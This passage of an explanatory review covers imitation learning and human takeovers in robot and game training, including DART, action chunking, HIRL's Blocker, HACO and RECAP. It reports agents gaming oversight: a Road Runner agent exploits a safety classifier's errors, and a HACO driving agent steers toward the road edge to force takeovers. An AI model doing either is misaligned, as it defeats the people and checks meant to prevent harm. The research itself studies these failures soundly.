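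Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger and plain cloning on four simulated walking and running figures. On high-dimensional tasks such as a simulated humanoid, DART lowered the expert's total reward during training by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When people taught a robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than cloning on average. The 5% figure is an average, so a single jolt could still do a lot of harm, for example beside a cliff.

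Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that noise of a fixed size can be enough, with no need to adjust it to the learner. Their recipe has three parts:

1. The expert records some attempts normally and others with noise of size σ added to every command.
2. The recordings store the command the expert intended, without the noise.
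3. The learner clones the combined data once, and never acts during training.

The squared error in use is then at most of order T/σ² times the squared prediction error on the combined recordings. This bound grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially, even for machines that are unstable without the expert's control. The proof requires that the expert can bring the machine back after a disturbance, that the expert, learner and machine all respond smoothly, and that σ stays below a limit set by their smoothness.

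Noise in the expert's commands would also have distinguished the two systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, whose recordings were identical. It would have moved x away from zero, and the expert's next action would have shown how he responds. Random noise doesn't need to cover every direction equally, because a learner's mistakes also enter through its commands. The deviations that these mistakes enlarge most are therefore the ones that appear most clearly in the noisy recordings.

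In simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise in a single round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure. At one setting, the noise was about 0.4 per motor on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a strong push. Storing the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined the policy. The expert was a trained network, which, unlike a person, doesn't tire or get startled. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

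### Looking less often

The third remedy, action chunking, changes the policy rather than the recordings. The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking another observation. Two projects from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, introduced the current form of action chunking. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, nearly every large robot policy since then has used it. Some systems act for half a second to a second on one observation.

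This improvement is odd, since an agent that looks less often notices its errors later. Zeng and colleagues point out that the best robots trained by reinforcement learning instead replan as often as possible.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the machine's stability. Suppose a machine left to itself halves any deviation from its course at each step, and a badly copied policy adds 0.7x to a deviation of x. Each step then turns x into 0.5x + 0.7x = 1.2x, so after five steps the deviation is about 2.5 times its original size.

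Suppose the same policy plans five actions at once, so it has to predict where each action will lead, and it wrongly predicts that each step will multiply the deviation by −0.2. If the deviation starts at x, the policy plans to add 0.7x, −0.14x, 0.028x and ever smaller amounts. The first action still increases the deviation to 1.2x, but the later ones are too small to have much effect, so the machine's own damping reduces the deviation to about 0.06x after five steps. The policy is as wrong as before, but planning five actions at once gives it fewer chances to react to its own errors.

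Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, regardless of the horizon. The required length is usually short because it grows only logarithmically with the quantities that describe the machine's stability. The proof assumes that the machine is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy outputs only a target position, and a separate fast controller moves the arm there. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

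They also tested chunking on Tool Hang, a precise simulated assembly task. Their expert was a deterministic network that saw the full simulation state, so the benefit couldn't come from hidden information. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, but predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not. In an earlier test on the difficult stable system of Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four and eight actions also reduced the growth of errors.

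### A delay that works as well

Two papers from August 2026 dispute how much of action chunking's practical benefit comes from making fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. If chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, the delayed policy should fail, because it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy.

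The paper proves the same bound on compounding error for both. For an ordinary policy, an error of ε can grow in the worst case by a factor of order 2^T. If the learner can predict the expert's actions well k steps ahead, the bound for both chunked and delayed policies is of order

(k + 1)^(T/k) · ε.

With T = 100 and k = 20, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about four million, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee in practice. The factor falls because an older observation comes from when the agent had drifted less, so it looks more like the recordings.

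The table gives success rates, in percent, from the paper's simulated tests with human demonstrations. Libero-90 has 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and the other rows are single tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The last column gives results for a policy trained on chunks, but with the age of the observation picked at random for every action.

| Task | One action from the latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
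|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay did better than chunking on Libero-90 but much worse on Tool Hang. The paper attributes the difference to implicit ensembling. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and using these predictions in turn has an effect similar to combining several policies. A random delay also uses all of these predictions, and it came close to chunking on Tool Hang. Combining several separately trained policies helped even more, raising success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. When robots received 50 to 60 commands a second, a delay could no longer replace chunks, although chunks of five commands helped.

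The experiments also showed that people's actions are easier to predict from an observation several steps old than from the current one. In one task, the person paused after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy given only the latest image can't determine how long the pause has lasted, but an observation from before the pause provides that information. Across the 90 tasks, however, chunking wasn't most helpful in those where this effect was largest, so the paper concludes that memory explains only part of chunking's benefit.

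### How much is due to the expert's memory

Zeng and colleagues give memory a larger role. They trained policies that took two images as input and predicted 15 actions, then varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before the policy received new images. With human demonstrations, the success rate first rose with this number and then fell. In one simulated task, where a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into the tabletop, they also used demonstrations from a program that chose actions using only the current and previous states, and the best number was then one. When they gave the program hidden plans, pauses and repeated attempts at alignment, the best number rose again. Three other tasks showed the same difference between human and memoryless experts.

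The observed failures fit this account. Policies that observed the scene often would repeatedly line up the table leg without grasping it, or turn from a light switch toward a nearby knob and complete neither task. The expert might have made each of these movements, but the policy could not distinguish the ones it had already made from the ones it had not. Longer action chunks help by committing the policy to one plan.

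Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error separately on the table-leg task by adding demonstrations and expert corrections, both of which should reduce it. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the best chunk had four actions, so compounding error mattered there. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, each adding 40 corrections, also had little effect. The expert's corrections fixed missed insertions and similar slips, but not the endless aligning, because they also depended on memory.

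These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' test on Tool Hang, where chunks helped although the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the learner there had too few demonstrations, which would have increased compounding error. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful attempts could make the recorded behavior appear to depend on the past. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Tool Hang, and Zeng and colleagues tried their two measures against compounding error on only one task. The findings are compatible if compounding error determines the best chunk length when data are scarce, and the expert's memory determines it once data are plentiful.

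The practical advice differs, however, because if memory is the main problem, the policy needs a longer history and can then observe more often. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies up to 20 images, the best number of actions per observation fell to one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, the best such policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two images. To make the policy use the older images, they sometimes blanked out part of its information about the newest ones during training, much as ChauffeurNet's designers had hidden the trail. Performance fell again when the history was too long for the amount of data.

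The difference of 2.6 percentage points is small, but frequent observation also lets the policy react sooner to a pedestrian, a benefit that success rates in calm simulations don't measure. Chunks of actions that protect the policy from its own errors delay this reaction.

### Can a copy outplay the players it learned from?

A policy that stays on course is still only about as good as its expert. Games with rated players let researchers measure whether a policy can do better, and a prominent early test used StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a policy called AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. The cloned policy was rated above 84% of ranked human players, which is within the range of the players it copied. After reinforcement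 learning against other versions of itself, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of them.

That second stage still relied on imitation. Training started from the cloned policy and penalized departures from it, because random play would rarely discover a sensible strategy in such a complicated game. But the policy went from good to exceptional by playing and losing games in a simulator, where losing did no harm and used only computing time.

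A model trained only on demonstrations can sometimes outperform its demonstrators. Suppose that in a certain chess position, 60% of players find the best move and the other 40% split equally among four different mistakes. A perfect clone learns these probabilities. If it samples its moves from them, it errs 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always chooses the most probable move, it never errs in this position, because the players' errors are spread across several moves and each is less common than the best move.

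A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a policy favors its most probable moves. Each move's probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the probability of the best move in the example rises from 60% to 90%, and it approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chess policies only on the moves of games between weaker players. Policies trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 played at around 1,500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. Most of this gain came from a few positions in which one move mattered a great deal. A policy trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't clearly exceed them. *Transcendence* attributes this to a lack of variety in the data, since stronger players make fewer different errors to average out.

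For the same reason, averaging can't supply a strategy that is missing from the data. A move that no player makes gets almost no probability, and a lower temperature reduces it further. Lowering the temperature can also nearly eliminate a strategy that is in the data. If 5% of players find a brilliant move and 95% play an ordinary one, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the brilliant move's probability to about 0.3%. If most players make the same mistake, a model trained on their games makes it more often than they do.

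*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways in which a model can exceed its sources. It can follow each expert in the areas where that expert is strong, or combine what several experts know to solve a problem that none could solve alone. The second way can produce an answer that appears nowhere in the data, but the knowledge it combines still has to come from the experts.

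A chess policy from Google DeepMind shows that the result also depends on who the expert is. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in them. A network trained on about 15 billion of these evaluations reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without calculating ahead. It played far better than most of the people whose games supplied the positions, but remained weaker than Stockfish. Stockfish evaluates moves by searching through possible continuations, including losing ones, so the network benefited from the engine's exploration.

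Averaging demonstrations can also cause collisions in driving. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it. Zeng and colleagues warn of the same effect when a robot averages predictions that belong to different plans. Choosing the most common path avoids the collision, but it favors common habits even when rarer ones are safer. If one driver in twenty slows down beside a parked van in case a child runs out, a policy that copies the majority will drop that precaution along with uncommon mistakes.

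## Experiments with human takeovers in games and simulators

A person who can take over from a learner can let it practice while guarding against its worst mistakes. Saunders and colleagues used this arrangement with an agent that had to learn an Atari game by reinforcement learning without causing a single catastrophe.

In HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), a person sees the screen and the action the agent is about to take. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. Atari agents can need 100 million frames of practice, far more than anyone can watch, so HIRL also uses the person's decisions to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. The Blocker then takes over from the person.

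### Three games, two without a catastrophe

The experiment had three stages:

1. A new agent played a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours while a researcher watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker on those decisions. They set its threshold so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of stopping some harmless actions.
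3. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues declared one event in each game catastrophic.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
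| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well despite the blocking. In Road Runner, the agent died about once in 10,000 frames instead of once in 200, a large improvement but far from the goal.

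The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not supervised before. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by an agent with a different learning algorithm, and by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. However, the catastrophe in Pong depends only on the paddle's position, so it is probably among the easiest to recognize.

### Penalties without blocking

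For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not prevented from causing one. In all three games, these agents continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate that didn't appear to be approaching zero. This happened in Pong and Road Runner even though the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the episode. The result is less informative for Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm limited every reward and penalty to one point.

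In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on newer examples makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. Once an agent has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty, and further training can undo that learning. To test this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a protected agent attempted a catastrophe, varying whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

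| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions drawn from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choices while the agent was still learning raised the catastrophe rate, which suggests that they were not the main cause. Switching off learning lowered the rate in both rows. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. HIRL never removes the Blocker because an agent that is still learning can become dangerous again.

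### An agent that profits from the Blocker's errors

The first Blocker for Road Runner seemed to work until the agent had played about 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had found situations that the Blocker misclassified, probably because they looked unlike the examples the Blocker was trained on.

The scoring made this failure more likely. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than it could on the second. If the Blocker missed a way of dying that raised the score, the agent could find it by chance, and reinforcement learning would then make it more frequent. Covariate shift affects the Blocker as it affects a cloned policy, but here the reward also pushed the agent toward the Blocker's mistakes.

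Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The person's labeling errors had therefore caused many of the deaths, but not all of them. The researchers suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of oversight as the agent's behavior changes.

### The safer the agent, the longer the watch

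How long someone has to watch depends on how many catastrophic actions the Blocker needs to see. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to label one observation, ρ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N the number of catastrophe examples needed. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, there was one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 of them. That gives

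0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone, and it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. If it had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

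A safer agent thus takes more human time to supervise, because it rarely attempts the catastrophes that the Blocker must learn to block. Starting from a policy cloned from demonstrations would make early practice safer, but it would also make examples of catastrophes rarer. The safer agent still needs a Blocker on a long run, because at one attempt per 100,000 frames, it would attempt about a thousand catastrophes in 100 million frames.

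A person also has to watch for longer if the danger comes late. All three games had catastrophes at the start, but in Montezuma's Revenge an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

Faster labeling can help only to a limited extent, because Saunders and colleagues estimate that people need at least about a tenth of a second per label. They propose having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while the person is watching, so that ρ is small. Another option is to call the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory, but the method for deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues avoid the same difficulty in their theoretical work by assuming that the agent can measure distances exactly.

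### Catastrophes that begin many steps earlier

A catastrophe is locally avoidable if a different action just before it would prevent it. For example, the Pong paddle can avoid entering the forbidden zone by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer had to recognize the danger but didn't need to be good at the game.

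Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extended the approach to catastrophes that require earlier action. Their method, MBHI (model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention), combines Blockers with learned models of how the environment responds:

1. Before each action, MBHI uses the models to predict the next several steps under the agent's current policy.
2. Four Blockers, trained on a person's labels, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each predicted step.
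3. If the highest average estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one.
4. The procedure starts again from the resulting situation.

The PuckWorld test task shows why looking ahead matters. A puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version, it can stop from full speed in a single step. In the other, its maximum speed is 0.025 and can change by only 0.002 per step, so stopping takes 13 steps. In this second version, a Blocker that checks only the next action would intervene too late for the puck to stop. MBHI's lookahead was 1 step in the first version and 10 in the second. Ten steps are too few to stop from full speed, so the puck would have to turn as well as brake.

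Xu and colleagues gave HIRL the same Blocker and planner but no look-ahead. HIRL protected the quick-stopping puck but did not reliably protect the agent in the other four tasks, which included a robot arm and a four-legged walker. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in either version of PuckWorld and fewer than HIRL in the harder tasks. MBHI also sampled equal numbers of safe and unsafe training examples to counter the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues had found.

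A person supplied labels for about three hours each in PuckWorld and with the robot arm, and about five hours with the walker. At a tenth of a second per label, three hours would yield about 108,000 labels. Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, which kept dangerous examples frequent because the agent didn't quickly learn to stay away. This reduces the human labor estimated by Saunders and colleagues' formula, but it is easiest in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. For other settings, Xu and colleagues suggest using records of past accidents.

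Looking ahead also requires a reasonably accurate model. MBHI collected its first 100,000 steps with random actions before training its models, so it couldn't use them to predict danger during those steps. The near-zero result therefore depends on a period of random actions that would be hard to justify on a dangerous machine.

### Who decides when the person takes over

HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over, because drivers give poor labels when they can't feel how the vehicle responds. If control keeps switching between the driver and the learner, the vehicle seems to respond with a delay, and the driver may adapt by steering differently than usual. Kelly and colleagues compare this with pilots who overcorrect when they sense they have lost authority over an aircraft. Switching between two controllers in the wrong way can also make the system unstable, even if each controller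 is stable on its own.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger in a simulated drive between parked cars on a two-lane road. It learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the person's share of control shrank. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had begun to make the person's labels worse.

The drawback is that a person must watch continuously. Robot-gated methods try to avoid this by estimating when the learner needs help. SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second policy to predict whether the learner is about to deviate from the expert. This policy doesn't query the expert when it makes a prediction, but it must first be trained on comparisons between the learner and the expert.

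*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. For example, five networks might propose steering angles of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 degrees, which have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. In an unfamiliar place, they might propose −10, −4, 3, 9 and 17 degrees. The average is still 3, but the standard deviation is about 9.5, which suggests that the training data don't determine the right action there.

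*CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the rule as letting the learner act only if its average action is close enough to the expert's and the standard deviation is small enough. The first condition requires an action from the expert at every step. This avoids waiting for a human to decide to intervene, but a human expert would again have to supply actions while something else controls the machine.

The method also needs a limit on the learner's doubt. Kelly and colleagues set it to the learner's average doubt at the moments when the person stepped in, using the most recent quarter of the takeovers. They then tested the finished policy from different starting situations. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometer when its initial doubt was below the limit, and 7.5 when it was above. The person's takeovers had therefore provided a useful warning signal, although 0.6 collisions per kilometer would be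 unacceptable for a real car.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a task may be familiar to a robot and still require great precision, such as moving a fork toward someone's mouth. Their method therefore has the robot ask for help if a situation is either novel, as measured by disagreement among networks, or risky, as measured by a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task. The user specifies how often the robot may ask. At a setting of 1%, each threshold is set so that only 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed it. The robot regains control only after its proposed actions are close to the person's and the estimated risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a takeover, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

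In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The learners began with 30 human demonstrations and then practiced for 10,000 steps with takeovers. LazyDAgger, an earlier variant of SafeDAgger, encourages longer takeovers. The training figures in the table are averages over successful attempts.

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Takeovers per attempt in training | Human actions per attempt in training | Successes alone, out of 100 | Failures with a person available, out of 20 |
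|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No takeovers | – | – | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | The robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger | The robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 9 |
| HG-DAgger | The person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 0 |

The last column shows the risk of letting the robot decide when to ask for help. With LazyDAgger, the robot failed in nearly half of the attempts even though a person was available. ThriftyDAgger had no such failures, but 20 attempts can't rule out a true failure rate of 10%. Its better performance without human help may also be partly due to the larger amount of human data, since each takeover was much longer. However, when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots at once, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and the participants supplied slightly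 fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger.

ThriftyDAgger still lets the learner fail during training. Before the takeovers begin, the cloned policy runs on its own to collect data for estimating risk. Most of those attempts presumably failed, since cloning succeeded in only 24 of 100 tests even with additional demonstrations. Dropping a ring does no harm, but a robot that handles fragile objects would need another way to learn what is risky.

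An agent can also ask before it acts instead of handing over control. In Frye and Feige's *Parenting*, an agent in unfamiliar surroundings proposes two actions and waits for its "parent" to choose one or reject both. At the usual setting, it always asks the first time, and each question halves the probability that it asks again in the same surroundings, to about one in a thousand after ten questions. The experiments used small grid worlds and a programmed parent, so they didn't test whether a person would tolerate the questions or answer them correctly.

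### What the learner can infer from a takeover

HG-DAgger copies the person's actions after a takeover and discards the rest. But a takeover also suggests that something went wrong shortly before, and the absence of one suggests that the learner's behavior was acceptable. Expert Intervention Learning, a method by Spencer and colleagues, uses both kinds of information. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using takeovers to constrain the learner's estimates of how good its actions are. Actions that led to a takeover should receive worse estimates than those the expert allowed to continue.

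*RLIF* (2023) uses the expert's decision to intervene as a reward signal. The learner receives a negative reward just before a takeover and uses reinforcement learning to avoid similar situations. Nobody has to write a reward for the task, and the expert's corrections need not be very good, because the method relies more on when the expert intervenes than on what the expert does next. In principle, a person who can recognize a bad landing but can't land a plane could provide this signal. However, the learner has to reach situations where the expert intervenes to receive it, and *RLIF* leaves the safety of that exploration to future work.

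*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, a method that learns from both when a person takes over and what they do. During a takeover, training raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the agent's proposed action. The agent also receives a penalty at the first step of each takeover.

Without this cost, the agent learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, because this forced its supervisor to take over and produce the actions that the method valued. When tested alone, it never reached its destination. With a fixed cost for every takeover, the agent stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's late reactions. By the time the person steps in, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost then penalizes the correction.

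They solved this by making the cost depend on how much the two actions differ in direction:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's).

Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration. If the agent proposes (0.6, 0.8) and the person chooses (0.6, −0.8), they steer alike, but the agent accelerates while the person brakes, and the cost is 1.28. If the agent also proposes (0.6, −0.8), the cost is 0. The formula ignores the size of the action, so an agent that steers and brakes in the right proportion but far too gently also has a cost of 0.

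### Thirty collisions in fifty minutes

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with one person at a steering wheel in each run. The car had to drive past traffic, cones and warning triangles to reach its destination, and every collision counted as a safety violation. SAC and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained without a supervisor and received penalties for collisions. IWR, a method like HG-DAgger, gives extra weight to data from takeovers.

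| Method | Steps of training data | Safety violations in training | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| SAC with penalties | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| PPO with penalties | 1,000,000 | about 24,300 | 69% |
| Behavior cloning | 36,000 | None by the learner | 1% |

The supervised agent, HACO, reached about the same success rate as SAC with 1/92 as many violations. Most of that reduction came from needing only 1/33 as much driving. HACO also had fewer violations per thousand steps, about 1.0 compared with about 2.8 for SAC.

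Many accidents happened despite the supervision. A HACO run lasted about 50 minutes, with the person in control for 28% of the steps, and averaged a safety violation every 100 seconds. After training, the policy averaged 0.79 violations per trip driving alone, compared with 0.16 for the human expert. HACO's overseer had to react in real time, whereas Saunders and colleagues could pause or slow the game until the overseer had decided.

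Cloning was the only method in the table whose learner caused no violations in training, but it almost never reached the destination afterwards. HG-DAgger did little better. Li and colleagues explain that its few recovery examples carried too little weight among the rest, which fits IWR's much better result. The comparison is imprecise because they ran HG-DAgger and IWR once each and HACO three times.

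HACO's behavior also depended on how the person supervised it. When he intervened less often but for longer, the success rate fell to 40%. Because people usually slow down to rescue a car from danger, the agent learned to drive slowly and yield often at intersections, even when there was no emergency.

### People step in when progress stalls

Researchers often test these methods with a program that imitates a human supervisor, because real people are slow and expensive. These programs typically intervene when the learner's current action is much worse than the expert's. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether people do the same by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot in three tasks. The researchers used a separately trained policy to estimate, at each moment, how promising the robot's situation was.

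The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether people intervened or not. What distinguished takeovers was that the robot's situation had stopped improving, or had been getting worse, for some time. If V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, a takeover is likely when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ,

where k is the number of steps the person looks back and δ is the least progress he will tolerate. A simulated supervisor based on this rule ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people's interventions did.

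People's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations, and often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. For example, the robot might succeed by grasping an object from the left while its supervisor kept correcting it to grasp from the right. Copying every correction would then mix two strategies that each work alone.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use takeovers to guide exploration. Their method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the actions a person takes during an intervention, which makes the learner more likely to try them. The ordinary task reward then determines whether those actions work. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the person's preferences have less influence on the finished policy.

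A bonus for takeovers could recreate the problem that Li and colleagues found, in which the agent causes trouble to attract help. Suppose each step of a takeover earns a bonus of 0.5, completing the task earns 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. If the learner counted future bonuses, a ten-step takeover would add about 2.9 to the value of the mistake that provoked it, more than the reward for completing the task. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One predicts future task rewards and excludes all bonuses. The other adds the bonus for the current action only, which makes a correction more attractive without raising the value of the mistake before it.

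When four people supervised two simulated tasks, Q-OIL succeeded more often than five other methods and needed fewer interventions. RLIF failed to learn within the available practice time. If people step in only after a long stall, RLIF's penalty just before the takeover may fall on an action that had little to do with the problem, which could explain the failure.

The robots in these tasks could stall without doing any damage, so their supervisors could wait until progress stopped before intervening. A driver who sees a collision coming has to intervene sooner. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people time takeovers when a mistake cannot be undone. With Q-OIL, the robot also still learns by trial and error which corrections lead to success.

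## Trials on physical robots

When a physical robot fails, a person has to restore the scene, and a hard collision may break the gripper. Trials on hardware therefore give a more realistic picture than simulations do of the labor and damage involved in learning from an expert. However, researchers mostly choose tasks in which a failure does little damage, such as folding towels, so the results are better evidence of how well a robot learns from corrections than of how reliably a person can prevent accidents.

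### A drone among trees

Soon after helping to introduce DAgger, Stéphane Ross worked with other researchers to apply it to a small drone with a single camera. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), the drone flew forward at a fixed speed while the policy controlled how far it swerved left or right. After indoor tests, the researchers flew it in a park with few trees and in a dense forest. In one of these areas, it flew at about one meter per second and learned over three rounds of DAgger.

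The researchers restrained the drone with a light tether, but the half-trained policy still flew it into trees. In the dense forest, the main cause of failure was the camera's narrow view. The drone would swerve to avoid one tree and hit another beside it. A policy that responds only to the current image can't account for a tree outside the picture, so more labels alone would not have solved this.

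### How RECAP learns from attempts and corrections

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported a much larger trial in November 2025. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The robot in the main experiments had two six-jointed arms and three cameras. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then learned from further demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso, to give a starting policy for that task.

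Their method for improving that policy is RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. It does some attempts alone, while in others an expert watches and can take over by remote control, as in HG-DAgger. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how long the robot still needs to succeed.
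3. The policy trains on all the data again, with a label on each action that indicates whether it brought success closer than expected.

The predictions come from a simple reward. Every step costs 1, a successful last step costs nothing, and a failed last step costs a large constant. If V is the expected sum of future rewards, an attempt on course for success has a V equal to minus the number of remaining steps, and an attempt likely to fail has a much lower V. The advantage of an action compares the prediction at that moment with the prediction 50 steps later:

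A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

The arms receive 50 commands a second, so 50 steps take one second. Suppose the value function predicts that making an espresso will take 5,000 more steps, so V is −5,000. If it predicts 4,900 more steps one second later, the advantage is −50 − 4,900 + 5,000 = 50, which means the robot is one second ahead of the first prediction. If the cup starts to slip during that second and the prediction rises to 5,400 steps, the advantage is −450.

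An action is labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the latest attempts exceeded it. The policy receives the label as a short text alongside the images and learns which actions go with each label. When the robot works on its own afterwards, the policy always receives the positive label.

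RECAP can use the robot's failed attempts as training data because its policy learns them as examples of what a negative label means. A policy that simply copied them would learn to repeat the mistakes. A failed attempt can also contain many seconds of good actions, which keep their positive labels.

The expert's corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. This assumption is strong, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found in simulation that people's corrections were worse than their full demonstrations.

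### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured throughput (successes per hour) and success within a time limit. The table compares each final policy with the one that learned only from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
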